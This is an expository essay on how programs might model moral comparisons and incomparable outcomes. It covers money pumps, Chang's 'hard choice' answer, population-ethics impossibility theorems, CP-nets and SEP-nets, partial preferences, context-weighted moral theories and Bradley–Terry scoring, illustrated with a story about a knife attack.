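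Tarsney and colleagues take this conflict as a reason to doubt that outcomes are ever incomparable. They add that anyone who disagrees would do best to give up the principle that a gamble can be better only if one of its possible results is better than one of the other's. A program can easily do without this principle if it uses a set of rankings based on numerical scores. Let a wound have badness *w*, a robbery *r*, and the loss of the last $100 *e*. The first gamble always has a total badness of *w* + *r*, while the second has an average of *w* + *r* − *e*. The second is less bad for every *w* and *r*, so every scoring ranks it as better, even though the scorings rank the individual results differently. A program can't work this out from a partial order over the outcomes alone.

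### Choosing without a best option

A program can still act when no option is at least as good as all the others. Amartya Sen's rule is to reject an option only if another available option is better. Suppose Cara is too far away to twist Ben's arm in time. She can do nothing (B), rush at him too late (C), or shout to Ana to hand over the money (D). C is worse than B, and neither B nor D is better than the other, so the program rejects C and may choose either B or D.

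When neither outcome is better, a program that only models moral judgement can treat both as permissible, but one that has to act must still pick. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that every way of picking is flawed. Hidden weights bring back the comparison that was supposed to be impossible, arbitrary tie-breaking gives up the claim to follow human values, and asking a person each time doesn't scale. The objection to arbitrary tie-breaking is stronger when more is at stake. Wang considers it entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. It seems less appropriate for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother.

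Adding a second criterion for cases where neither outcome is better can make the program inconsistent. Suppose that in those cases it chooses the option that takes Cara more effort. Rushing at Ben (C) takes the most effort, followed by shouting (D) and then doing nothing (B). With all three options available, the program rejects C because it is worse than B, then chooses D over B because D takes more effort. But if B is unavailable, nothing rules out C, and the program chooses C over D. Its choice between C and D therefore depends on whether B is available, even though it doesn't choose B in either case. Compared two at a time, the options also form a cycle: C beats D, D beats B, and B beats C. Andersson and Herlitz describe the same problem using fruit as an example, and note that avoiding it requires further restrictions on how the program chooses.

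### The money-pump objection

Sen's rule can also lead to a bad result over a series of choices. Suppose Ben first demands $9,900. Ana refuses, which the rule allows because D+ isn't better than B. He raises the knife and demands the full $10,000, and this time she agrees, which the rule also allows because B isn't better than D. She ends up with D when she could have had D+.

A trader can exploit an agent with such gaps. In Andersson and Herlitz's version, a pear is better than an orange, and an apple is incomparable with both. The agent takes an apple when it could have had a pear, swaps the apple for an orange, and then pays a little to swap the orange for a pear. It has now paid for a pear it could have had for free. This argument is weaker than the money pump against circular preferences, because the stamp collector in that example wanted every swap, while this agent is only permitted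 to make its first two choices. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, nevertheless holds that money pumps can support every axiom, including completeness, of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid pursuing a strategy worse than another available to it. An agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Such an agent would refuse the orange after turning down the pear, and Ana would refuse to pay $10,000 after refusing to pay $9,900.

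This policy stops the pump, but it has a drawback. Ana now lets Ben stab her rather than pay him, because she refused a slightly better deal a moment ago. If Ben had demanded $10,000 from the start, she could have paid. Many people would say she should ignore the earlier offer, since she can no longer accept it. The policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down.

Broome uses a similar puzzle to argue for vagueness. On the first day, Sartre's student chooses to stay with his mother, although he could travel to Britain fairly safely. On the second day he changes his mind, but by then only a more dangerous route is open. If the options are incomparable, he has no more reason to stay on the second day than on the first. If "better" is vague, he has more reason to stay on the second day, because the dangerous journey is better than staying on fewer sharpenings of "better"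 than the safe one was. In Ana's case, though, the two demands differ by only $100, so vagueness would give her very little extra reason to refuse the second.

A program that only judges stories doesn't trade, so nobody can make it lose money through a series of trades. It may still have to judge characters who make such choices. Readers would probably think Ana had negotiated badly, and the program can reach that judgement only if it includes the rejected offer among her hypothetical alternatives.

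### Chang's proposal for hard choices

Most AI systems can give three kinds of answer to a choice between two options: the first, the second, or either. In the 2025 paper, Chang proposes adding a fourth, "hard choice", for options that are on a par. The system would then ask people to decide, and it would learn from their decision.

Chang's example is a hiring program that finds two top candidates. Arun is more productive, while Bing is a more creative problem-solver and a better team player. The program labels them a hard choice and alerts the hiring committee, which can respond in two ways:

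- It can commit to a value, such as productivity. The program then makes the smallest increase in the weight of productivity that puts Arun ahead, without changing the rankings it has already given, and uses the new weight for later candidates.
- It can "drift", which means choosing Arun for good reasons but without deciding that productivity matters more. The program records the choice but continues to treat the two as a hard case.

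Chang thinks that a real commitment can make an option better, so the program can't replace the committee by predicting what the committee would say. If the committee only pretended to commit, the program would later miss some choices that were hard by the committee's own values and flag some easy ones as hard.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to build simplified "toy" versions of the system. The team is also working on an app that helps people identify and think through hard choices in their own lives. The philosopher Kit Fine is supplying the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options instead of a value for each one. Chang acknowledges that the system will be difficult to build and that waiting for people could make it too slow for some uses.

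Wang stresses the last point, because a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. Wang also observes that people have long let ordinary software choose for them without requiring it to recognise hard choices. Advanced language models, Wang adds, can already describe a choice as hard and explain why. But this doesn't show that a model can tell incomparable options from equal ones.

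The fourth answer could be useful even if Chang is wrong about parity, since all the theories above give some reason for a program to treat a hard choice differently from a tie. It is less clear who would make the commitment when a program judges somebody else's act. If Ana has resolved never to give in to threats, then on Chang's account B might really be better for her than D. The program would have to get her resolution from the story, and asking its users to commit wouldn't help.

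### Impossibility theorems and uncertain rankings

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, has a different argument against complete rankings. It comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no complete ranking can satisfy certain sets of plausible principles. One of the simpler proofs uses four populations:

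1. In H, everyone is very well off. H+ makes these people slightly better off and adds many others whose lives are barely worth living. Improving some lives and adding worthwhile ones shouldn't make things worse, so H+ is at least as good as H.
2. Z has as many people as H+, but they are all equally well off, at a level just above that of the added people. If H+ contains enough added people, the gain in equality makes Z at least as good as H+.
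3. Z+ is the same as Z except that everyone is slightly better off, so Z+ is better than Z.
4. Life in Z+ is still barely worth living, so H is at least as good as Z+.

The first three steps make Z+ better than H, which contradicts the fourth. Training a system on human feedback doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking. Some philosophers give up one of the principles, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which one to reject.

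Eckersley suggests letting the system be uncertain, and proves how uncertain it has to be. With a partial order, it must leave at least two of the steps unranked. If it left only the fourth unranked, the other three would still make Z+ better than H by transitivity. The system could instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each principle must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a circle of *n* + 1 steps, at least one probability must be 1/(*n* + 1) or more.

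A system can act more easily with probabilities than with a partial order. It could choose whatever is most likely to be best if the lead over the alternatives is large enough, and otherwise ask a person. For a system that uses a partial order, Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better act, and considers none of them ideal. The list also includes treating the unranked outcomes as equally good, though the program shouldn't then store them as tied.

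The theorems show that anyone with a complete ranking has to reject a principle that seems true. One of those principles may well be false, so the theorems don't prove that the correct ranking has gaps. Andersson and Herlitz also note that, according to Arrhenius, other problems in population ethics remain even if the ranking has gaps. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and fairness, but these proofs depend on adding people. The knife story has the same three people in every ending, so the case for leaving B and D unranked has to rest on the small-improvement argument.

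## Comparisons that depend on circumstances

Whether it is better for Cara to twist Ben's arm or leave him alone depends on whether he is attacking someone. The two options are comparable, because the answer is obvious once that fact is specified. The program therefore needs a way to store a comparison together with the circumstances in which it holds.

Everyday comparisons leave out most of the circumstances they depend on. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant a square one of about the same height, wood and price, not just any square table. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) quote this story in *CP-nets* to explain ceteris paribus comparisons, which are claims that one thing is better than another when everything else is equal.

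A listener can guess which other things Hansson meant, but a program needs them specified. Suppose it stores the claim that during an attack, it is better for Cara to twist Ben's arm than to leave him alone, other things being equal. If Ana's stab wound is one of those other things, the claim is false, because Ana is stabbed in both cases or in neither, and twisting the arm only adds a bruise. The claim is true only if the wound can change with what Cara does, and the program needs some model of cause and effect to work out how her action affects it.

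Exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose a programmer enters the claims that it is better not to twist people's arms and that it is better to twist the arm of someone attacking with a knife. In *A problem about preference*, the philosopher Gillies examines a standard way to turn such claims into one ranking, which counts a situation as at least as good as another if it complies with every claim that the other complies with. When Ben attacks, twisting his arm complies only with the second claim, and leaving him alone complies only with the first. Neither ranks above the other, so the program can't count what Cara did as better.

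The obvious repair is to let the more specific claim win, but Gillies gives a case where you can't tell from the claims alone which one is more specific. Suppose it is better to go to the pub if Alex is going, and better not to go if Chris is going. You know that Chris never goes without Alex, and that Chris is going tonight. You should stay at home because Chris's presence is the exception, but you need to know Chris's habits to tell that.

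### A table for each variable

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, avoid this problem by making the programmer deal with each circumstance separately. The programmer describes outcomes with a set of variables and lists any parents each variable has, meaning the other variables that affect which of its values is better. For each variable, a table ranks its values under every combination of its parents' values. Each row of the table is a ceteris paribus comparison.

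Here is a net for the knife story with three variables. The second depends on the first, and the third depends on the second.

| Variable | Circumstance | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Any | Ben doesn't attack | Ben attacks |
| Force | Ben attacks | Cara twists his arm | Cara leaves him alone |
| Force | Ben doesn't attack | Cara leaves him alone | Cara twists his arm |
| Doctor | Cara twisted his arm | A doctor examines the arm | No doctor examines it |
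| Doctor | Cara left him alone | No doctor examines the arm | A doctor examines it for nothing |

These five rows cover eight outcomes, which make 28 pairs. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty variables with two values each give over a million outcomes, but 80 rows are enough if no variable has more than two parents.

The program compares outcomes using worsening flips. A worsening flip changes one variable to a value that is less preferred given the current values of its parents, and leaves the other variables unchanged. One outcome is better than another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second.

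| Outcome | Does Ben attack? | Does Cara twist his arm? | Does a doctor examine it? | One worsening flip leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 2, 4 or 7 |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | 3 or 8 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 4 or 5 |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | 6 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 or 8 |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | 7 |
| 7 | Yes | No | No | 8 |
| 8 | Yes | No | Yes | – |

Outcome 1 is the best and outcome 8 is the worst. The only unranked pair is 4 and 5. In outcome 4, Cara twists the arm of a harmless man and nobody examines it. In outcome 5, Ben attacks, Cara twists his arm and a doctor examines it. These two outcomes are unranked because no chain of flips connects them. The only flip from 4 leads to 6, and from there chains lead only to 7 and 8. The flips from 5 lead to 6 and 8, and no chain from either leads back to 4.

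Boutilier and colleagues explain this pattern with a net of the same shape. Outcome 5 has one failure, at the top of the net, while outcome 4 has two failures further down. In the net, one failure in a parent matters more than one failure in its child, but the net doesn't determine whether two failures lower down are worse than one at the top.

That order of importance follows from holding everything else equal; nobody entered it. In outcome 2 the doctor's visit is pointless, and in outcome 3 Cara has hurt a harmless man, who then gets the visit he needs. The program ranks 2 above 3 because the row about force applies whether or not a doctor comes. That ranking seems right here, but it would be wrong if the pointless visit kept the doctor from a dying patient.

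### What a CP-net can't express

The net also ranks outcome 3 above outcome 5. They differ only in that Ben attacks in 5, and it is better if he doesn't. This is defensible as a ranking of what happens, but it is useless for judging Cara, since she has no excuse in 3 and is protecting Ana in 5.

A more basic comparison, between different harms, is missing. Suppose the variables were the harms themselves, one for Ana's wound and one for Ben's bruise. No wound is better than a wound, and no bruise is better than a bruise, but each of these claims is about changing one variable while the other stays fixed. The program therefore can't determine whether ending A, where Cara bruises Ben, is better than ending B, where Ben stabs Ana. The three-variable net gives the right answer about Cara only because the programmer entered it as a row. The earlier method, which pairs harms, can derive that A is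 better from the judgement that a stab wound is worse than a bruise.

Ties are also dangerous. Suppose a program should be impartial between Ana and Eve, so the programmer enters a tie between Ben stabbing one and Ben stabbing the other. It is also better for the doctor to go to whichever woman he stabbed. Together, these reasonable judgements produce a contradiction:

1. If Ben stabs Eve, it is better for the doctor to go to Eve than to Ana.
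2. The doctor going to Ana when Ben stabs Eve ties with the doctor going to Ana when he stabs Ana, because only the victim has changed.
3. If Ben stabs Ana, it is better for the doctor to go to Ana than to Eve.
4. The doctor going to Eve when Ben stabs Ana ties with the doctor going to Eve when he stabs Eve, which is where the chain began.

An outcome now ranks above itself. Boutilier and colleagues found the same contradiction in an abstract example and suggested merging the two variables into one or letting each depend on the other. The programmer could also leave the two victims unranked, though only later versions of CP-nets allow this.

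Some preferences require variables that depend on each other. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also chooses the dish to suit the wine. Only a net with a cycle of dependence can produce these preferences. Fairness can have this structure too. If two boys broke a window together, it may be better to punish each boy if the other is punished and to let him off if the other is let off. Nets without cycles are always consistent, but a net with cycles can rank an outcome above itself, so the program has to check for this.

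### How long a comparison takes

Finding the best outcome is easy in a net without cycles. The program gives each variable that has no parents its best value, then works through the other variables, giving each the best value given its parents' values. Comparing two outcomes that differ in one variable is also easy, because the program only has to look up one row of that variable's table.

Other comparisons can take much longer, because the program has to search for a chain of flips, and a chain can change a variable and later change it back. Outcomes 2 and 7 differ only in whether Ben attacks and whether a doctor comes. Yet the shortest chain between them has four flips. Cara twists Ben's arm, he attacks, the doctor doesn't come, and finally Cara leaves him alone after all. (The chain isn't a sequence of events, only a proof that 2 is better than 7.)

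The difficulty depends on the shape of the net. These results are for variables with two values:

| Shape of the net | Difficulty of comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Tree: no variable has more than one parent, and there are no cycles | Time grows in proportion to the number of variables |
| Polytree: at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows | Polynomial time |
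| No cycles, and at most one route between any two variables along the arrows | NP-hard, even with no more than three parents per variable |
| Any net, including those with cycles | PSPACE-complete |

Computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve every NP-hard problem quickly, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. Goldsmith and colleagues proved the result in the last row by showing that a program able to compare outcomes in any CP-net could also solve a standard kind of planning problem, with flips in place of actions. The limit of three parents comes from *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018), which lowered it from six. The paper left open how hard it is to compare outcomes when variables have more than two values. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) describes comparing outcomes as PSPACE-complete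 for consistent nets in general.

These are worst cases, and a net for a short story may be small enough to search completely. A program can also do an easier check, whether it could place one outcome above another without contradicting the net. If the net has no cycles, the program can use this check to put a list of outcomes into a consistent order, in time proportional to the number of variables times the square of the number of outcomes. But the order will include arbitrary choices. If the program puts outcome 4 above outcome 5, for example, it shouldn't report that 4 is better.

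In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) consider CP-nets promising for ethics because CP-nets express conditional judgements without numbers. They also think programs need compact models whose verdicts people can understand, which is a reason not to rely only on machine learning. However, they warn that a CP-net can't represent every ordering, and that slow comparisons could be unacceptable when an agent has to choose quickly between two catastrophic options.

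### When people think a rule may be broken

CP-nets would be a more convincing model of moral judgement if they predicted what people think. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) tested an extended version of CP-nets on the rule against cutting in line. They assume that if people prefer one decision's impact on others, they also consider that decision more acceptable.

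They recruited 407 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2020 and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined waiting in line at a deli, for a single bathroom or at airport security. Of the 25 scenarios, 12 took place at the deli, seven at the bathroom and six at the airport. In one deli scenario, a customer wants to ask the cashier for a new spoon without waiting.

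Participants judged whether cutting in line was acceptable, yes or no. They also rated how it would affect the cutter, various people in the line and everyone together, and how likely the situation was. They then answered a question about what would happen overall if people could always cut in line for this sort of reason. Half the participants judged first and half rated first, but the order made no detectable difference in any scenario.

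Acceptance of cutting in line varied gradually from one scenario to the next, so participants weren't simply applying the rule "no cutting", or the slightly subtler rule that people may cut if they don't want the main thing the line is for. Their verdicts were most closely related to ratings of what would happen if everyone could do the same. The benefit to the cutter had no detectable effect on the verdicts, which is surprising if people weigh all the consequences. Location also mattered, with the airport differing from both the deli and the bathroom.

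Awad and colleagues take this to mean that people use a quick rule in some cases and think about consequences or possible agreements in others. The data fit that account, but they would also fit if people first decided that the person cutting in line was wrong and then gave pessimistic ratings to match.

To model these judgements, the researchers built what they call a SEP-net, for scenarios, evaluations and preferences. It sorts variables into three kinds:

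- Scenario variables describe the circumstances, such as the location and the reason for cutting. They have no parents and no better or worse values.
- Evaluation variables are estimates, such as how much the last person in line would suffer. They can depend on the scenario and on other estimates, and a function gives each one a value between 0 and 1.
- Preference variables work as in a CP-net, but can depend on variables of all three kinds.

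The program does not rank outcomes in different scenarios against each other. This solves the problem with outcomes 3 and 5 in the knife story. If Ben's attack is a scenario variable, the program compares Cara's options during an attack, and separately her options without one, so it never ranks unprovoked arm-twisting above defence. The drawback is that judging Ben requires another net in which attacking is a choice, because the attack is a circumstance only from Cara's point of view.

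The researchers then tested whether SEP-nets could predict individual answers. They trained them on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times. Two versions did slightly better than XGBoost, a strong general-purpose learning method, and much better than a single support vector machine, an older method. The researchers didn't tune the competing methods, which could account for the small lead over XGBoost.

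The test also provides little evidence about new situations. The networks learned a separate function for each combination of location, reason and rating, so they can only predict verdicts in scenarios that appeared in the training data. They couldn't predict the verdict in a 26th scenario, though people can judge one easily. Cutting in line was the only preference variable and had just two values, so comparing outcomes never required searching for a chain of flips. The study supports the idea that circumstances and estimated consequences affect when people accept an exception, but it doesn't show that people rank whole outcomes as a CP-net does.

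### Partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment, wanted to reconstruct a person's values from much smaller pieces. In *Partial preferences and models*, he splits a description of the world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which are everything else. A partial preference compares two foreground values, *y+* and *y−*. It holds if, for every *z* in the background set, *y+* with *z* is better than *y−* with the same *z*.

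This resembles a row in a CP-net, except that the background set contains only values in a reasonable range. If someone is deciding whether to walk or run home, Sweden's economy and the distance to the Voyager 2 space probe are irrelevant, but the distance would become relevant if the probe were about to land on the person's head. In a CP-net, a variable that isn't a parent is irrelevant whatever its value, so the programmer would have to make the probe's distance a parent of running. Armstrong's definition is closer to how people talk, but a program needs someone to specify the reasonable range, and Armstrong observes that people's sense of it is implicit, incomplete and often wrong.

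Armstrong proposes using one-step hypotheticals to find out someone's partial preferences. These are brief descriptions of a situation that lead the person to imagine it and reach a preference. For example, a programmer could ask whether it is better for Ben to end up with a bruise or for Ana to end up with a stab wound.

Longer questions can involve several preferences. Armstrong imagines ten firefighters who could save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10% chance that all ten would die. To answer, he considers the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the risks that firefighters accept, and whether the gamble is equivalent to one certain death. Armstrong doesn't count the final answer as a partial preference, because it combines many partial preferences through a chain of reasoning. A programmer who stored only "don't send them in" would lose most of the preferences behind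 that answer.

The first definition compares only two foreground values, so it can't express "the more people smile, the better", which ranks three smiles above two and two above one. Armstrong therefore replaced it with a preorder, a reflexive and transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. For smiles, the preorder compares worlds that have the same background but different numbers of smiling people.

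He also proposed a way to turn such a ranking into utilities. In the simplest case, where the worlds form separate chains, the method spaces the worlds in each chain two points apart and centres the chain on zero. A chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2, so the top world in the longer chain scores higher than the top world in the shorter one.

A reader showed that irrelevant details could reverse this comparison. If we add two copies of the worst world to the chain of three, each with a single atom in a slightly different place, and there is an extremely weak preference between the copies, the chain's five worlds get −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Its top world has moved from 2 to 4 and now scores higher than the top world of the other chain, although neither world has changed. The method of comparing harms by equal steps had a similar weakness, since inserting a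 new kind of harm changed how many bruises a stab wound outweighed.

Armstrong replied that the preference about atoms should be a separate partial preference with a very low weight. That prevents the reversal, but somebody then has to supply the weights. Another reader objected that centring every chain on zero gives a chain of wonderful worlds the same average as a chain of dreadful ones. Armstrong proposed adding a preference that ranks the wonderful worlds above the dreadful ones. Both replies depend on information that the original comparisons don't contain.

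A third definition compares pairs again. It uses a function that changes one feature of a world, such as by removing one person, and ranks each world above its changed version. Repeating the change produces a chain of worlds, so this definition can also express "the more people smile, the better". It doesn't require every foreground value to make sense with every background, which is useful because an idyllic village can't have a trillion inhabitants. But it still gives definite differences in utility only between worlds in the same chain.

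### Who acted, and how

All these methods rank outcomes, but moral judgement also depends on who acted, how and why. If Cara bruises Ben's arm, people judge her differently depending on whether she was stopping an attack or hurting him for fun. In the earlier bomb example, throwing the bomb and throwing a guest onto it each killed one person, but people accepted only the first.

The usual reply is to include these facts in the description of the outcome. "Cara bruises Ben for fun" and "Cara bruises Ben to protect Ana" are then different outcomes, and the second can rank higher. Philosophers call this consequentialising a moral theory. In a CP-net, the programmer could add Cara's motive as a parent of the force variable.

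*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) translates sets of norms from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, into CP-nets without losing any of their meaning. A contrary-to-duty norm concerns what someone should do after breaking another norm. In the row about the doctor, for example, Cara shouldn't twist a harmless man's arm, but if she does, a doctor should examine it. After the translation, a computer can check whether the norms contradict each other by looking for an outcome that ranks above itself.

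Including circumstances in the description of each outcome makes the ranking much larger. Ten harms that may or may not occur give 1,024 outcomes. Recording which of three people acted, and whether they did so deliberately, carelessly or by accident, raises the number to 9,216. A more serious problem arises if the description includes everything about the situation. As Dietrich and List point out, the ranking then only restates the verdicts in another format. A program also couldn't learn from it, because no option would appear in more than one story.

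Dietrich and List propose representing a moral theory in two parts. The first specifies which properties matter in each context, and the second specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. A program would find the relevant properties of each option and permit any option whose set outweighs or ties with the set of every other option.

They distinguish three kinds of property, using meals as an example. Being vegetarian is a property of the meal itself, whatever else is on the menu. Having two or more options is a property of the menu. Having the most calories depends on both, because the same meal may have the most calories on one menu but not another. They define a theory as consequentialist if only properties of the first kind ever matter.

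Satisficing utilitarianism shows why the distinction is useful. It permits any option that produces at least 80% as much welfare as every alternative. If two options produce 85 and 100 units, both are permissible. If an option that produces 110 becomes available, the threshold rises to 88, and the 85-unit option is no longer permissible. No transitive ranking fits these verdicts, because 85 would have to be level with 100, and 100 level with 110, while 85 was below 110. The theory is simple in Dietrich and List's format, because the only property that matters is whether an option produces at least 80% of the welfare of every alternative.

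The format can also explain verdicts, which a ranking can't. A program with only a ranking can explain why Cara may twist Ben's arm only by reporting that the outcome is better, while one with relevant properties can report that it prevents a stabbing. The reasons matter even if the program is only meant to predict people's judgements, because two theories can give the same verdict on every story the program has been given, for different reasons, and then give different verdicts on the next one.

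But a theory in this format can still be trivial. If any property is allowed, the relevant one can be "being this option in this situation", and the theory is again a list of verdicts. Dietrich and List would exclude such properties, so someone has to decide which properties could matter morally. Nearly any pattern of verdicts can be written as a ranking if the descriptions are detailed enough, but the ranking is useful to a program only when the same few properties recur from story to story.

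### Giving moral theories different weights in different contexts

Circumstances could also affect how far a program should trust each moral theory. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, study programs that combine several theories. Each theory scores every action, and the program averages the scores, weighting each theory by its credence, which represents how many people support it. Szabo and Modgil argue that people's support for theories in simple, imagined dilemmas is a poor guide to real ones, where consequences may be hard to predict, established rules may not fit, or the best action may demand too much of someone.

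Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient who will die without help. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, favours the insulin. A rule to help people in immediate danger, with a credence of 0.4, favours the patient. But FROBO has little time or computing power, so its prediction of whether the blockade will continue is unreliable.

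Szabo and Modgil therefore adjust the credences separately for each action. For the left room, they multiply utilitarianism's credence by the reliability figure, 0.1, and leave the other theory's credence unchanged, which gives 0.06 and 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because FROBO can reliably predict that it would save one person. A more cautious method uses the smaller of the credence and the reliability figure instead of multiplying them, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room after rescaling.

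Utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while the rule scores them 0 and 3. With the cautious method, the left room gets 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. With the original credences, the left room gets 0.6 and the right room still gets 1.2, so FROBO would have saved the patient anyway. This example therefore doesn't show that context changes the decision.

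In a second example, the adjustment does change the decision, with a strange result. Both theories now prefer the left room:

| | Score for left room | Credence for left room | Score for right room | Credence for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Under two-level utilitarianism, an agent follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences elsewhere. The theory has a rule for the right-hand room, so its score there is reliable and its credence rises. FROBO chooses the right-hand room, although each theory ranks that room lower. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an action that every theory ranks above another should also rank above it in the combined ranking. Szabo and Modgil prove that both of their adjustments can violate this principle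 when the program averages scores.

They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox and not necessarily a fault. In the best-known example, women had higher admission rates than men in most of Berkeley's largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, FROBO's average for the right room relies mostly on the theory that gives high scores, while its average for the left room relies mostly on the theory that gives low scores.

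The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify the choice. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, they become 1 and 0. The theory still prefers the left room by as much as before, but the averages become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and the paradox disappears. Subtracting a constant can change the decision only when the credences vary by action, because the decision can then depend on where each theory puts its zero, which an interval scale leaves open. The adjustment also loses information. FROBO's predictions about the left room are equally unreliable under both theories, so rescaling restores the original credences, and the left room's average doesn't reflect that unreliability.

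Szabo and Modgil trace the need for these credence adjustments to "thin" representations, which reduce a moral theory to a ranking or a set of scores and omit how and why it reaches them. A program with a record that the utilitarian score for the left room came from a hurried guess about a blockade could re-evaluate the guess directly. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people make these adjustments or should make them.

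## Giving each outcome a number learned from people's choices

FROBO could average its scores only because Szabo and Modgil had chosen them for the example. A programmer who wants scores that reflect what people think can estimate them from people's choices. The usual method is to show people pairs of outcomes, record which one each person judges better, and look for a set of numbers, one per outcome, that fits the answers. A program can then compare any two outcomes by subtracting their numbers, even if nobody has judged that pair.

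### When numbers can replace a ranking

If there are finitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ranking is enough to give them numbers that match it. One way is to give each outcome the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is also at least as good as everything Y is at least as good as, so X's number can't be lower. If X is strictly better, its number is higher, because X's count includes X and Y's doesn't. The ranking must be complete for the program to infer that an outcome with a higher number is better.

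When there are infinitely many outcomes, it may be impossible to represent a complete and transitive ranking with numbers. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes a system that sorts values into layers. An action that does better in a higher layer ranks above the alternatives, however it does in the layers below. In one example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take Carla's without asking, though she is diabetic too. A selfish Hal puts his own life in the top layer and takes the insulin. If Hal is egalitarian, he puts both lives there, so the gain and the loss cancel out. The choice then depends on property rights, which are in the layer below, and he doesn't take the insulin.

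Badea scores each effect as 1, 0 or −1, but also allows any value in between. With two layers scored this way, such as life ranked above property, no single number per action can reproduce the ranking. Each possible score for life would need its own stretch of the number line, with room for every possible score for property, and the stretches couldn't overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible scores for life than there are fractions. This problem doesn't arise for a story with a short list of endings.

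The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent only an order. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what else is needed for the differences between the numbers to be meaningful. The person has to rank lotteries, in which chance decides the outcome, and this ranking also has to be complete and transitive and meet two more conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if A is better than B, replacing B with A in any lottery makes the lottery better.

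A programmer could use this to measure B by giving A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, then asking a person what chance of A, with C otherwise, would be as good as getting B for certain. If the answer is 5%, B's utility is 0.05. The step from A down to B is then 19 times as large as the step from B to C, which is plausible, since C only adds a bruise to the stabbing. However, the answer may also depend on how the person feels about taking risks, so it isn't purely a measure of harm.

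### What a number for D decides

In the ranking with gaps, A was better than every other ending, B was better than C, and D had no ranking against B or C. If the program keeps 3, 2 and 1 for the first three endings, it has to put D somewhere below 3:

| Number for D | D against B | D against C |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2 and 3 | D is better | D is better |
| 2 | Equally good | D is better |
| Between 1 and 2 | D is worse | D is better |
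| 1 | D is worse | Equally good |
| Below 1 | D is worse | D is worse |

Every row gives an answer for both comparisons that people had declined to make. D's number also ranks it against every outcome the program has scored in other stories, such as a wrecked car or a broken window.

The programmer could always give a better outcome a higher number without assuming that every higher number means a better outcome. That would preserve the gaps in the original ranking, but the program would also need to store that ranking to identify which numerical differences to ignore.

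### Fitting scores to votes

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, is a standard way to get scores from pairwise choices. If *u*(X) is the score of X, then:

> Chance that someone judges X better than Y = 1 / (1 + e^(*u*(Y) − *u*(X)))

This is a logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give X a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. An equivalent form is easier to work with by hand. Each outcome has a positive strength *s*, equal to e raised to the power of its score, and the chance that X wins is *s*(X) / (*s*(X) + *s*(Y)).

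Suppose that 100 people vote on each of three pairs:

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 90 | 10 |
| A or D | 80 | 20 |
| B or D | 50 | 50 |

A has 170 wins, D has 70 and B has 60. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks scientific proposals this way, gives a simple fitting procedure that starts with equal strengths. For each outcome, it divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the pair's combined strength, adds up the results, and divides the outcome's wins by that sum to get its new strength. It then repeats the calculation with the new strengths.

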